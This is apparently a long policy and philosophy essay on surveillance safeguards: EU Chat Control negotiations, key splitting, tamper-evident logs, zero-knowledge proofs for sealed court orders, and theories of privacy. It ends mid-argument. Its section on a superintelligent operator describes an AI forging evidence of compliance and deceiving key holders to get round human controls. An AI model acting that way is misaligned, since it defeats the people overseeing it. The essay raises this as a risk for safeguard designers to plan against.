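In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a regulation under which authorities could order online services to search for known and new images of child abuse, and for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them. The proposal, which opponents call Chat Control, covered end-to-end encrypted messages. It did not specify a technology, but Abelson and colleagues argue that a service could comply only by scanning people's devices or giving up the encryption.

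Both of the EU's lawmaking bodies rejected that part. In 2023 the European Parliament demanded that a judicial authority approve each order, for a limited time and as a last resort. The Council, which represents the member governments, agreed on its position only in November 2025, dropping compulsory scanning altogether, according to reports collected in Tsai (2025), *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*.

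Meanwhile, companies have been scanning voluntarily. EU law normally forbids them to monitor private messages, but in 2021 the EU made a three-year exception for finding child abuse, which it later extended. In March 2026 the Parliament voted by one vote against the automated assessment of unknown content, and the exception lapsed that spring. The EU revived it in July through procedures that Cyprus Mail's *Only one Cyprus MEP votes against controls on chat platforms* (2026) calls "Byzantine-like". The new version, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, as *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) explains.

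The permanent regulation is still under negotiation, but by June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of it too. They still disagree about whom companies may scan and for what. The Parliament wants to limit searches to specific suspects and known images, with a judge's approval. The Council prefers to let companies go on scanning unencrypted messages without suspicion. According to the Council's note on the talks of 29 September, summarised in *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), its negotiators had no mandate to accept the Parliament's model for private messages. The Council also insists that the law must not hinder or delay voluntary searches for known images, new images and grooming. A German diplomatic cable from November lists at least nine governments that want all three kinds of search.

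The Council is resisting a limit to individual suspects because companies might then find fewer abuse images than they do now, according to Council documents reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026). One proposed compromise is a "search plan", in which a company would set out its technology and its safeguards against errors. The search could cover parts of a service or, "where possible", individual users, and that wording is loose enough to allow a search of almost any scope.

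Even the agreement on encryption may not hold. According to the German Bar Association, Ireland, which is chairing the Council, has proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The association warns that this could allow client-side scanning (Reuter, 2026, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*). Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), a campaigner's account. The member states' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a new mandate, and the next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. Reuter thinks it far from certain that the negotiations will finish then. If they don't, the interim rules will continue to apply until 2028.

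### Which purposes spread

Abelson and colleagues fear that scanners would eventually search phones for dissidents' pictures, material that infringes copyright or the faces of missing children. Apple never released its scanner, so its history can't show whether the fear was justified.

Their best historical example is Green Dam, a program that China ordered manufacturers to install on every new PC from 2009. The government advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. The government was probably deceiving people from the start rather than gradually widening the program's purpose, but the case does show that people can't rely on what an operator says a scanner is for.

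Fingerprint matching has spread to new kinds of material. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared list of fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, much like the lists they already used for child abuse images. Since 2021 a service called StopNCII has let adults submit fingerprints of their own intimate pictures so that platforms can block copies posted without consent. Many people would welcome both uses. Both uses mostly concern what people post on platforms, which is very different from searching the private files on their phones.

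A less obvious kind of purpose creep has occurred in the fight against child abuse. A match with a known image reveals almost nothing except contraband. To find new images, software has to analyze what a picture shows, and to find grooming it has to read conversations. The aim stays the same, but the search loses the narrowness that made it acceptable. In 2021 Google's software flagged a father in San Francisco who had photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account, the New York Times reported the following year. A scanner that only matched known images would almost certainly not have flagged the photograph, because it was new.

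The European exception for voluntary scanning has also lasted longer than planned. Lawmakers adopted it as a three-year measure, but it will now run until 2028, and the Council wants to make it permanent.

Other extensions failed. The Commission did not get compulsory scanning of encrypted messages, despite the strong emotional appeal of its cause, and the Parliament let the voluntary rules lapse. But a majority of one is not much protection, and the lapse lasted only a few months. Some narrow searches seem to stay narrow without any such struggle. Many photocopiers block the copying of banknotes, which Abelson and colleagues mention as a properly limited purpose. It probably helps that the photocopier only blocks the copy and doesn't report anyone.

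Apple's cryptography and the Princeton proofs would have been most useful against secret changes to the list. But apart from Green Dam, the extensions that have happened were public. Companies announced them or legislators voted for them, usually for reasons that sounded good at the time.

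## Who must still be trusted

A common objection to all these techniques, that they only move the need for trust to somebody else, is partly right. A scientist who orders DNA through SecureDNA doesn't have to trust the screening service not to read her order, because it can't. But she does have to trust the people who compile the list of hazards, write the software and hold the keys.

One way to test the objection is to divide the work of running a monitoring system into separate jobs and ask how much harm a dishonest person could do in each.

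| Job | What people must trust | What reduces the trust needed | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what counts as a threat | The list or rule covers only real threats | Published criteria, approval by several bodies, proofs that particular items are not on the list | Somebody's judgement about each entry |
| Building the sensor or code | It does what its designers describe and nothing more | Public code, outside audits, attestation | Flaws and hidden functions that auditors miss, and the makers of the hardware |
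| Holding the keys | Too few holders will conspire to open the data | Splitting the key, replacing the shares, requiring several approvals | The holders' independence |
| Supplying the data | The records are true and complete | Digital signatures, spot checks, comparison of separate sources | False records with valid signatures, and events that nobody records |
| Acting on alarms | Investigators look only where the alarm points and treat people fairly | Narrow outputs, tamper-evident logs, proofs that each search had approval | Searches outside the system, and how officers behave in person |
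| Changing the rules | Nobody widens the purpose | Approval by several bodies, a public record of every change | A government that changes the rules openly and lawfully |

One organisation often does several of these jobs, as the SecureDNA Foundation does, so a single failure can affect both the software and the keys. Appointing an overseer for each job would bring back the recursive oversight problem. The more promising controls avoid a chief overseer, either by dividing power among people who can block each other or by publishing evidence that anyone can check.

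### Dividing the keys

Suppose a court, a privacy regulator, a parliamentary committee, a university and a foreign research institute each hold one of five keys, and any three of them together can open the data. Suppose also that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9 per cent.

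This is much better than the 10 per cent risk with a single holder. But now add a 5 per cent chance that one government captures all five, for example by threatening them or replacing the people in charge. The total becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8 per cent.

Most of the remaining risk comes from the capture, so adding more key holders hardly reduces the total. With nine holders, any five of whom can open the data, the chance that enough independently corrupt holders conspire falls to about 0.09 per cent, but the total risk is still 5.1 per cent.

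So the benefit depends on the holders' independence, which cryptography can't guarantee. A computer can verify that three holders approved a request, but not whether they decided separately or all obeyed the same minister. Their independence depends on who appoints them, who pays them and who can imprison them, as well as on technical details such as whether they all run the same software. A foreign holder is harder for a government to capture, but may have its own reasons to refuse or to leak. Under a world government there would be no foreign holders, and Bostrom concedes that such a government would have a single point of failure.

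Requiring all five keys would cut the risk of an ordinary conspiracy to one in 100,000. But if each holder is unavailable or wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the time, the system will fail to open in 41 per cent of emergencies. If any three of the five keys are enough, it will fail in 0.9 per cent. Someone worried about tyranny would accept many more refusals than someone worried about a pathogen that could kill billions.

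These figures also leave out honest mistakes. The holders will usually learn about a case from the agency that wants their approval, perhaps in the middle of the night, and the agency will tell them that many lives are at stake. Five honest people who receive the same false information may all say yes.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

An ordinary log is a file, so whoever controls the computer can edit it. A tamper-evident log makes edits much harder to hide because each entry contains a hash of the one before. If an official deletes the record of a search she made on Tuesday for her ex-husband's address, the hash in the next entry will no longer match. She could recalculate that hash and all the later ones, but anyone who had kept a copy of Wednesday's final hash would notice the change.

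The operator might also keep two logs and show the auditors a clean one. To guard against this, people in different places compare the latest hash they have received, and any mismatch reveals the second log.

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. Chrome and Safari generally reject a website's security certificate unless there is evidence that its issuer submitted it to public logs. A bank can watch the logs to see whether someone has obtained a false certificate in its name. This works well because the bank has a strong reason to look and will recognise a false certificate at once. A log of secret searches has no such reader because the people with the best reason to object don't know that anyone has searched for them.

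### Proof that officials followed a secret rule

Zero-knowledge proofs can partly make up for outsiders' inability to read a secret rule. Suppose a border agency uses such a rule to decide which travellers to question. For each traveller, it publishes cryptographic commitments to the rule, the traveller's data and the decision, then proves that applying the rule to the data gives the decision. Anyone can check the proof without seeing any of the three. If the agency publishes its commitment to the rule beforehand and uses the same one for everybody, people can also be sure that it didn't invent a harsher rule for one of its critics.

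If a traveller later sues, a judge can order the agency to reveal the rule it committed to, and the agency can't substitute a milder one. A commitment would also help with random checks, where an official might otherwise keep redrawing until a particular name came up. The agency can commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a number that someone else draws in public, so that neither side controls the result.

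These proofs show that the agency applied its rule consistently, but the rule can still be terrible. A rule that flagged everyone who had visited a mosque would pass if the agency applied it to every traveller. The agency could also prove, for example, that changing a person's recorded religion would not have changed the decision. But the rule might still use an address or a first name to much the same effect, so somebody has to work out what the agency should prove.

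*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Goldwasser and Park, applies similar methods to laws that governments keep secret for national security. The public could verify that secret records obey the secret rules and that nobody has back-dated them. The paper opens with a passage by Kafka about a people whose laws only the nobles know, which also shows the limits of the proposal. Kafka's people are already convinced that the nobles apply the laws scrupulously, but they still find it extremely painful to live under laws they don't know.

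### Public accountability for sealed court orders

American police can use a court order to obtain someone's emails or other data from a technology company. The judge often seals the order, which keeps it out of the public record. The judge also often forbids the company to tell the customer. Secrecy makes sense during an investigation, but Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge, complained that courts forget to unseal many orders afterwards. The targets can't appeal because they don't know about the orders, and companies find it cheaper to cooperate. Smith also thought neither Congress nor the public could tell how much surveillance there was. In 2016 Google alone received 27,850 requests from American law enforcement agencies, concerning 57,392 accounts.

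Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system that would keep the orders secret while letting the public check the procedure:

1. When a judge signs an order, she posts a commitment to it on a public ledger that nobody can edit, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The police send their request to the company. They post a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge proof that it matches an order on the ledger.
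3. The company posts a commitment to the data it hands over, and a proof that the order covers them.

When the seal expires, anyone can ask the court to reveal the order, and the court can't claim the order never existed. The system would also make forgery harder. Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under their system, the prosecutor would have needed a judge's digital signing key as well.

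The courts could also publish statistics without collecting each other's records. Each judge would split the number of orders she has issued into twelve random-looking shares and send one to each of twelve appeals courts. To see how the total can still be recovered, suppose there are only two judges and three courts. One judge has issued 17 orders and the other 9, and everyone keeps only the last two digits of any sum.

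| | Court A | Court B | Court C | Sum, last two digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge's shares | 64 | 81 | 72 | 17 |
| Second judge's shares | 23 | 50 | 36 | 09 |
| Each court's total, last two digits | 87 | 31 | 08 | 26 |

The three courts publish only their totals, which add up to the correct 26. No court learns either judge's number unless all three pool their shares. In a simulation on one computer, Frankle and colleagues calculated a total for 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds, which would be enough for the roughly 900 federal judges. Counting how many judges had issued more than a given number of orders took tens of minutes for a few hundred judges, which would be acceptable for a report published once or twice a year.

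The ledger itself can leak a little information. In a quiet district, a gang might notice that the local judge had just approved some surveillance. A judge could avoid this by signing on behalf of a group of courts, though outsiders would then learn less about where surveillance takes place.

A more serious weakness is that no technology can force people to record what they really do. The company can report the police if they send it a different request from the one they posted, and the police can report the company if it hands over too much. But if the two cooperate and post nothing, the ledger will look normal. Frankle and colleagues leave this case to the trial judge, who should check the ledger before admitting the data as evidence. That is sensible for ordinary crime but works less well for preventive policing, where officers may break up a plot or watch someone for years without going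 to trial.

The FBI's past misuse of phone records suggests how much the system might catch. Julian Sanchez, writing for the Cato Institute in 2013, reported that the Justice Department's inspector general had found FBI staff ignoring required procedures, making false statements to phone companies and to the court that supervises intelligence surveillance, and improperly obtaining journalists' records. Superiors had later tried to cover up some of this. A public ledger would probably have exposed demands with no valid authority behind them and made the cover-up much harder. But it would not have exposed a false statement that persuaded a judge to sign a genuine order.

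According to MIT CSAIL (2018), Smith hoped court administrators would embrace the idea once the proof of concept became reality. The federal courts don't appear to have adopted it.

### Threat lists that have to stay secret

Publishing a list of biological threats could help an attacker. But if the list is secret, outsiders can't check it, and an official might add something unrelated to biological weapons.

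The secret part of such a list can be fairly small. SecureDNA's consists mainly of newly discovered hazards and, as Sherman and colleagues point out, the particular altered versions of known pathogens on the list, which someone planning an attack would want to know. The curators also choose new versions from time to time, so stolen information about them goes out of date. A government could publish its criteria and all the well-known entries, and keep only the rest secret.

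Outside inspectors could examine that remainder and confirm that every entry meets the published criteria. It would help if a civil liberties group chose some of them and foreign scientists chose others, so that they had opposing interests. But each inspector might leak the list, so there could be only a few, and everyone else would have to trust their findings.

Delayed publication works better for court orders than for pathogens. A wiretap usually stops being sensitive when the investigation ends, but a method for making a virus may be more dangerous in twenty years, when the equipment is cheaper. The curators could still publish entries they removed after judging them harmless. This would give the public some evidence of how good the curators' judgement had been.

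People can also judge a secret list by its effects. If every match automatically went to an official outside the agency, who could see what had matched, that official would soon discover an entry for abortion drugs. If only the agency received the matches, it could secretly keep the names without ever accusing anyone. The rule about who is told of a match therefore matters at least as much as any proof about the list.

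### Systems kept on standby

Bostrom argues for building a surveillance system before anyone needs it, mainly because a reliable one would take many years to build and the need could arise suddenly. A leading laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it for mass destruction. So a government might install the capability early and leave most of it switched off.

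Bostrom counters his own suggestion by quoting a warning about warrant-only home cameras from Sanchez's article for the Cato Institute, which opposed the National Security Agency's (NSA) bulk collection of American phone records. Bostrom calls the danger "turnkey totalitarianism", echoing William Binney, a former NSA official. In a *Wired* interview quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2012), Binney held his thumb and forefinger close together and said America was "that far from a turnkey totalitarian state".

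Dividing the keys reduces this danger less than it might seem, because a standby system has to resist capture for as long as it exists. Suppose the invented figures for the five key holders are yearly risks, and each year is independent of the last. Over 30 years, the 0.9 per cent risk grows to about 23 per cent and the 5.8 per cent risk to about 83 per cent. The real risks might be far lower, but they would still add up every year, while the system would bring a benefit only if the emergency happened.

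Keys also protect archives better than they protect sensors. If an archive exists only in encrypted form, a government without the keys can't read it. But a camera that is switched off has nothing to decrypt, and a government that controls the camera can replace its software. Physical obstacles are more convincing for sensors. A state could keep the devices in warehouses, or install them without an essential part. Finishing the installation would then use up days or weeks of the warning time, which might be too long in the emergencies that worry Bostrom most. But if the work needs thousands of people, many of them will have a chance to refuse, and the public will notice.

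A standby system is also hard to test because it has no period of normal operation in which its flaws could appear. The government would have to either switch on an unproven system during a crisis or test it on the public beforehand. It could test the system on volunteers and find many faults, but it would learn little about how officials behave when they are frightened.

The rules for switching the system on can also change, sometimes without a new law. The phone records programme relied on a law that let the government demand records "relevant to an investigation". Officials argued that every American's records qualified because some would probably become relevant to an investigation one day. *Statement of Julian Sanchez* (Sanchez, 2013), his testimony to the Senate that December, describes a pattern of powers that the public had understood as limited when Congress granted them.

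Software has an advantage over written rules. An agency can reinterpret the word "relevant" in a secret memo, but a program that accepts only one phone number at a time will keep doing so until someone changes the code, and a public log can record the change. An AI inspector that works from written instructions loses much of this advantage because it must interpret them.

### Guarantees that citizens can't check

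Even if all these controls worked, most people couldn't verify them, because hardly anyone can check a zero-knowledge proof or inspect a chip. Bostrom's worry that people who feel watched will become guarded therefore applies whether or not anyone is watching, and rumours of abuse will spread faster than mathematical explanations. There is some evidence that people do become guarded. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. The fall happened without the government threatening any of the readers, though things other than the revelations may have contributed to it.

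People can reasonably depend on some things they can't check themselves. Few passengers could inspect a jet engine, but they board the plane because engineers, regulators and rival manufacturers have examined it. Secret surveillance is harder to trust in this way because abuses may never become public, whereas everyone hears about a plane crash. Sanchez remarked that officials who misuse such information don't tend to publicize it. Public confidence in aviation comes from a long record of visible failures and repairs, which a secret system can't easily acquire.

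Where possible, it is better to use controls that people can understand. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the secret ballot as an old example of a controlled information flow. Voters don't need cryptography to see that their ballots are mixed together in a box, and rival parties can watch the count. A shutter over a camera lens is also more reassuring than a certificate about the camera's software. Some monitoring, such as a search of encrypted purchase records, can't be physically limited in this way.

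The kind of monitoring matters too. People don't seem to speak more cautiously near a smoke detector, and a check on DNA orders will never affect most of the population. The objection is much stronger against a device that listens in everybody's home, because a proof that it reports only bomb plots will probably not make people forget the microphone is there.

Public confidence can also be too high. A government could advertise its zero-knowledge proofs to people who don't realise how little the proofs cover. Trask and colleagues warn that some privacy tools may reduce accountability, and encryption that stops officials from reading the data will also stop journalists. Nielsen is extremely uneasy about a related shift of power to people who understand and build technology. Citizens who can't check a system have to choose which experts to believe, so it matters that some of those experts work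 for the system's opponents.

### A superintelligent operator

Some of the cryptography would still hold if the operator were an AI system far more capable than any human. A single share of a split key reveals nothing, however capable its holder is, and the same is true of SecureDNA's blinded hashes. Frankle and colleagues recommend this unconditional secrecy for very sensitive uses such as national security.

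The proofs of honesty are weaker. If a commitment hides its contents perfectly, many different contents must be consistent with it. Otherwise, a powerful enough computer could work out the right one. An operator with enough computing power, or a mathematical method that nobody else knows, could therefore commit to one document and later reveal another. The short zero-knowledge proofs that Frankle and colleagues use also rely on limits to what a cheat can compute. A superintelligent operator might be able to forge evidence that it had obeyed the rules, even if it could not read the sealed data.

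The AI could persuade or deceive the key holders instead of breaking any codes. The same skill would work on all five, so their failures would no longer be independent, and five keys would protect little better than one. The holders might even ask the AI whether to approve its own request, since it would know far more about the case than they did.

A ruler who wants to misuse a surveillance system run by people needs analysts and police officers, some of whom may refuse or talk to a journalist. Bostrom mentions, in a note on rulers who might kill their own citizens, that a centralised AI police force could reliably suppress resistance. If an AI operator both raised the alarms and acted on them, the ruler would no longer need those analysts and officers, and an old protection against tyranny would be lost.

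A government could keep much of the benefit of automation while giving the AI very little power. Humans could hold the keys, store copies of the log on paper or discs that no computer can alter, and decide what to do about each alarm. They could also use the simplest system that works. Checking DNA orders against a list or counting bubbles in a tube doesn't require superintelligence. If only a superintelligent AI could perform a search, people would have to trust the AI and whoever trained it.

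### Trust removed, spread and moved

Cryptography can remove the need for some kinds of trust, not just relocate it. If a screening service can't read the orders it checks, customers don't have to trust it, or anyone in its place, not to read them. Similarly, if many people hold copies of a log, they don't have to trust its keeper not to back-date entries. Both protections depend on sound mathematics and competent programming, which outsiders can examine.

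These techniques spread trust among several key holders and several people who may change the rules, and the benefit depends on how independent those people are. Trust in police officers' discretion mostly shifts to the people who define the threat and build the detector. This can be an improvement, because a few hundred pages of criteria and code are easier to inspect than the private conduct of thousands of officers. But a mistake or a hidden function in the code will affect everyone at once. The techniques do least to prevent false data and to control what officers do after an alarm.

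These controls therefore protect much better against a rogue official than against a united government. An analyst who wanted to spy on an ex would find the data locked, need her colleagues' approval and leave a record in a log she couldn't edit. A government that controlled the courts, the regulator and the legislature could satisfy all these controls and still search for its opponents.

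## Whether monitored people's rights are still infringed

Suppose a government uses software to check a chemistry teacher's purchases and messages every night for ten years, looking for signs of a biological weapon. The system works exactly as intended. It never flags her, no human reads her data, and no official misuses it. Nobody asked her permission, and she would have refused. Whether the government has wronged her depends partly on what the right to privacy protects, which philosophers dispute, and partly on whether privacy is the only thing at stake.

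### If nobody learns anything

On access accounts, a person loses privacy only when somebody actually obtains information about her. Macnish (2018) defends this view in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* with the example of a man who leaves his diary in a coffee shop. He returns half an hour later and finds it on the table of a stranger, who has not opened it. Macnish thinks the man lost no privacy, even though he had no control over the diary while he was away.

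Macnish draws the same conclusion about the American and British agencies whose mass collection of internet data Snowden exposed. In his view, they don't violate people's privacy by storing emails that nobody reads, but they may still harm those people. In another version of the story, the stranger hasn't opened the diary but pretends she has, and demands £100,000 for her silence. The owner keeps his privacy but loses his security, which Macnish considers worse than having a discreet stranger read every page.

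He also looks at who bears the risk. While the owner has the diary, he decides what happens to it and suffers if he decides badly. Once the stranger has it, she could gain by selling its secrets, and the owner would be harmed. A state that holds everybody's messages is in a similar position. Encryption can change this because a state that can't read the messages without other people's keys has much less to gain from holding them.

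On this account the teacher has lost no privacy, as long as a program's reading doesn't count as access. Macnish assumes a human reader and leaves open whether it does. He concedes that if automated searches do count as access, the agencies committed a gross violation against everyone whose data they searched.

### Whether a machine can invade privacy

Richard Posner, then an American federal judge, argued in a 2005 newspaper article that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", because a computer is not a sentient being (quoted in Healy 2005, *Posner forgets himself*). He added that sifting by computer protects privacy, since it keeps most private data away from intelligence officers. He accepted that legal limits apply once a program has picked out a conversation and an officer wants to examine it (quoted in Young 2006).

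The Nation's *Computer Programs Are People, Too* lists others who have used the argument: a US attorney defending the scanning of all email on Harvard's network, Google defending Gmail, and the NSA responding to Snowden. According to Open Rights Group's *Automate and chill*, David Omand, a former head of the British agency GCHQ, argued that computers don't get curious and can't be bribed or blackmailed. Language models have since turned out to be fairly easy to trick, however. *Automate and chill* replies to Omand that European data protection law treats access by machines and by humans alike, on the assumption that some human is always in charge.

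Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, tries to refute Posner's claim that analysis by a machine doesn't invade privacy. He poses a dilemma. If the machine understands what it analyses, it breaches the person's privacy just as a human reader would. If it doesn't, a human has to finish the analysis, which also breaches her privacy. But a human finishes the analysis only for people whom the machine has flagged, so a machine without understanding leaves everyone else's privacy intact.

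In 2009, Müller could write that almost everyone agreed computers understood nothing. A machine that understands is now a more serious possibility, though whether today's language models understand what they read is controversial. But an AI inspector is useful because it behaves as if it understands that a fermentation tank and a business plan together indicate a brewery. Posner's argument is therefore strongest for crude detectors, such as a program that compares DNA orders with a list, and weakest for the inspectors that could catch an unexpected plot. Sentience isn't quite the right test anyway, since a sniffer dog is sentient but reveals less about people than a search program does.

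Erasing an inspector's memory may not prevent a rights infringement. Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's *Too Much Info* (2020) discusses a case from the philosopher Adam Moore in which someone with no short-term memory looks into another person's safe with an X-ray device and immediately forgets what he saw. Moore thinks this violates the owner's right. Even a defender of an access account might agree, because the viewer did briefly see the contents.

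A different reply to Posner is that a program's power matters more than whether it understands what it reads. In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, Chopra and White argue that the test is what an artificial agent is able and empowered to do with the data, even if no human reads it. Chopra (2014), in *Programs as Agents, Persons, or just Programs?*, gives the example of a credit card company's program that decides, by a secret method, that a customer's purchases follow a "high-risk pattern". If the program then blocks her card, learning that no human looked at her purchases is unlikely to comfort her. By this standard, the program that checked the teacher was a threat to her if it could have sent the police to her door, even though it never did.

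### Control over information

On control accounts of privacy, someone violates a person's rights by taking away her control over who obtains information about her. But control is hard to define. In a 1975 article, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a man who invents a device that can see through walls. His neighbours no longer control who sees them at home, but it would be odd to say that he violates their rights before he points the device at a house.

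Mainz and Uhrenfeldt distinguish two kinds of control. A person loses "republican control" over information about her as soon as somebody is able to get it, but she loses "negative control" only when somebody tries to get it and she can't prevent it. They claim that only a loss of negative control violates the right to privacy, and only if another person is responsible for the loss. On this view, the inventor doesn't violate anyone's right to privacy until he aims his device.

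Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's main argument against access accounts is a case in which Smith taps the telephone of his neighbour Jones, who is away for months and never uses it. Smith learns nothing about Jones, but they think he has clearly violated Jones's right to privacy. Macnish discusses a similar case, in which a couple play music at their window to defeat a spy's laser microphone. He thinks the spy has done wrong by attempting a violation but hasn't succeeded in one. The same seems true of Smith, much as someone who shoots at an empty bed does wrong without killing anybody.

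Compulsion can also take away control. In Mainz and Uhrenfeldt's imaginary country of Futuria, the law forces everyone who turns 20 to give very personal information to one of 50 companies. A citizen named Sarah may choose the company, but she may not refuse them all, so Mainz and Uhrenfeldt think the law violates her right to privacy. They accept that, on this view, modern states constantly infringe privacy by obtaining people's financial and medical records, though often for good reasons. Nissenbaum, who thinks of privacy as the appropriate flow of information, would say that people give up no privacy when they give information to the tax authority.

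Their account has less obvious implications for the teacher. They say that the NSA violated people's right to privacy by storing their data, even if no employee ever looked at it. But by their definition, she loses negative control only if somebody tries to obtain her information. With secure computation, the operators try to find out only whether she matches the description of a plotter, and they can't learn anything more. The system then violates her right only with respect to that one fact. A right to conceal that one isn't planning mass murder seems fairly weak. As Reason explains, the US Supreme Court gave no weight to a comparable interest when it held that a dog's sniff for contraband isn't a search.

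Mainz himself later doubted this kind of control theory. In *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, he argues that a theory based on negative control reduces to the access account.

In *Did the NSA and GCHQ Diminish Our Privacy?*, Menges (2020) also defends a control account but reaches the same verdict as Macnish. He uses a thought experiment from debates about free will. A neurosurgeon has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for Obama if he shows any sign of doing otherwise. Jones votes for Obama of his own accord, and the chip does nothing. He couldn't have voted differently, but the vote still seems to be his own. Menges thinks privacy requires a similar kind of control. If information about a person reaches others, it should be because she let it.

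Suppose the NSA has a record that Anna emailed her psychotherapist on Friday at noon, but nobody has looked at it. Anna can still tell the agency herself, so on Menges's account she has kept her privacy. Asgarinia argues that this account always has the same implications as the access account. Menges disagrees, because only the access account implies that a person loses some privacy when she freely confides in a friend. If being read by software doesn't count, neither account implies that the teacher has lost any privacy.

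### Thomson's doubt

Thomson suggested that the right to privacy is a cluster of other rights, mainly people's rights over their own bodies and belongings, and she doubted that there was any separate right to privacy. For example, if a man keeps a picture in a safe and someone looks at it with an X-ray device, she can explain the violation without mentioning privacy, because the man's property rights include a right that others not look at the picture.

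If she is right, whether the system infringed the teacher's rights depends on what it did to her body and belongings. A search of her suppliers' sales records did nothing to either. A scanner on her phone would use her property against her will, and Bostrom's freedom tag would hang around her neck. Two systems that reveal equally little could therefore differ a great deal in the rights they infringe. But companies hold most of the records worth searching, so someone who relied on property rights alone would have little basis for objecting to a government that read them all.

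### Power that nobody misuses

Philosophers in the republican tradition think that a person is unfree whenever somebody has unchecked power to interfere in her life, even if he never uses it. Their usual example is a slave with a kind master. Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, argues that losing privacy can put a person under such power even when she doesn't know about the loss and nobody interferes with her afterwards. *How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) goes further, arguing that a state's likely capacity for mass surveillance dominates citizens whether or not the state carries it out. On that view, even Bostrom's standby system could make people less free while it was switched off.

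For a republican, the teacher's freedom depends on whether officials could have misused the system and who would have stopped them, so ten years of good behaviour don't settle her case. If officials could have read her messages but chose not to, she was in the position of the slave with the kind master. She was much freer if nobody could have read them without the consent of several independent key holders. Republicans can therefore credit cryptography with preventing abuses even if those abuses would never have happened anyway, which is hard to do on an access account.

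A united government can lawfully change all such controls, and the republican account also gives this shared weakness the most weight. *Surveillance, freedom and the republic* argues that the power of surveillance has outgrown the institutions that republicans traditionally rely on to restrain governments. It proposes an "antipower" dedicated to surveillance, together with stronger privacy. Secure computation would seem to serve privacy better than it serves the antipower, since it can hide people's data but can't make a regulator stand up to a minister.

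The republican account is more plausible as a measure of how much a system endangers people's freedom than as a test that a system passes or fails. As a test, it might condemn too much, because armies could shell any town and locksmiths could enter most houses. Republican theorists can answer that a locksmith who broke in would go to prison, so his power isn't unchecked. But no government's power is perfectly checked, so every government would fail a strict test.

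The disagreement is partly about terminology. Menges thinks the agencies may have acted wrongly by weakening people's protection against the power of others, though he doesn't call that a loss of privacy. Macnish worries about much the same vulnerability. All three views therefore support objections to a huge readable database. They differ more about a sealed system, which could fully satisfy Macnish but still trouble a republican.

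### What a theory of privacy leaves out

The teacher may mainly resent that the government forced her to take part in a search when she had given it no reason to suspect her, an objection that has little to do with privacy. Compulsion matters less when it is a condition of doing something dangerous. A biologist who orders synthetic DNA can expect somebody to check the order, just as a pilot can expect a medical examination. But if the system covers everyone's messages, the teacher can avoid it only by giving up most of ordinary life.

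She may also become more cautious. Macnish compares mass collection with Jeremy Bentham's panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know when the guard is watching and so behave as if he always were. People who fear the state may avoid protests or keep unpopular opinions to themselves, whether or not anyone reads their messages. Even a perfect system can have this effect. The government could prevent this by hiding the system, but then nobody outside could check what it did.

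Some people have more to lose from monitoring than others. A civil servant who wants to tell a journalist about corruption has nothing to fear from software that she knows reports only bomb plots. If she can't be sure that's all it reports, she may stay silent, leaving the public unaware of the corruption. This harms people who were never monitored, and is easy to overlook in a theory of the individual's right to privacy.

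A false alarm is worse for the person flagged than automated screening alone, because a human then looks at their information. A critic reviewing Posner's argument in The New York Review of Books considered a scheme in which computers would screen every call and email in the country and agents could follow up on whatever seemed suspicious. Even if the screening infringes no right, the follow-up can be an ordinary intrusion into the life of someone who has done nothing wrong.

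Müller gives an example of how weak such suspicions can be. In 2006 the Washington Post reported that an American terrorism database held 325,000 names. Officials replied that it covered only a little over 200,000 people, because some names were listed under variant spellings. They had coded about 32,000 entries as "armed and dangerous" but given them the lowest handling code, so nobody would tell the FBI if one of these people turned up. Müller concludes that the suspicions weren't substantial. He argues that a flag from data mining alone isn't sufficient legal ground for breaching someone's privacy, so investigators need independent evidence before they go further.

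The right to be free of unreasonable searches limits how the police may respond to an alarm. They could first run a second automated test, then ask a question that any innocent person could easily answer, and enter a home only if a judge agreed that the evidence was strong enough. Structured transparency can record these steps and limit what each one reveals, but being arrested would still be painful.

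### A lower threshold for smaller harms

In his later work, Menges distinguishes infringing a right from violating it, and uses "violation" only for unjustified infringements. In *The right to privacy and the deep self*, Menges (2024) explains that strangers who read someone's emails may be justified if that is the only way to prevent doomsday, but they still infringe her right. This view fits threshold deontology.

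A search that infringes no right has no threshold to meet, and one that infringes a right only slightly may have a lower threshold, at least for those who think the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. This has both a good and a bad side, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose that in a country of 60 million people, compulsory cameras in every home would be permissible only if they prevented at least a million deaths. Suppose also that a sealed search of everyone's purchase records is a hundredth as serious, and that the threshold falls in proportion, to 10,000 deaths.

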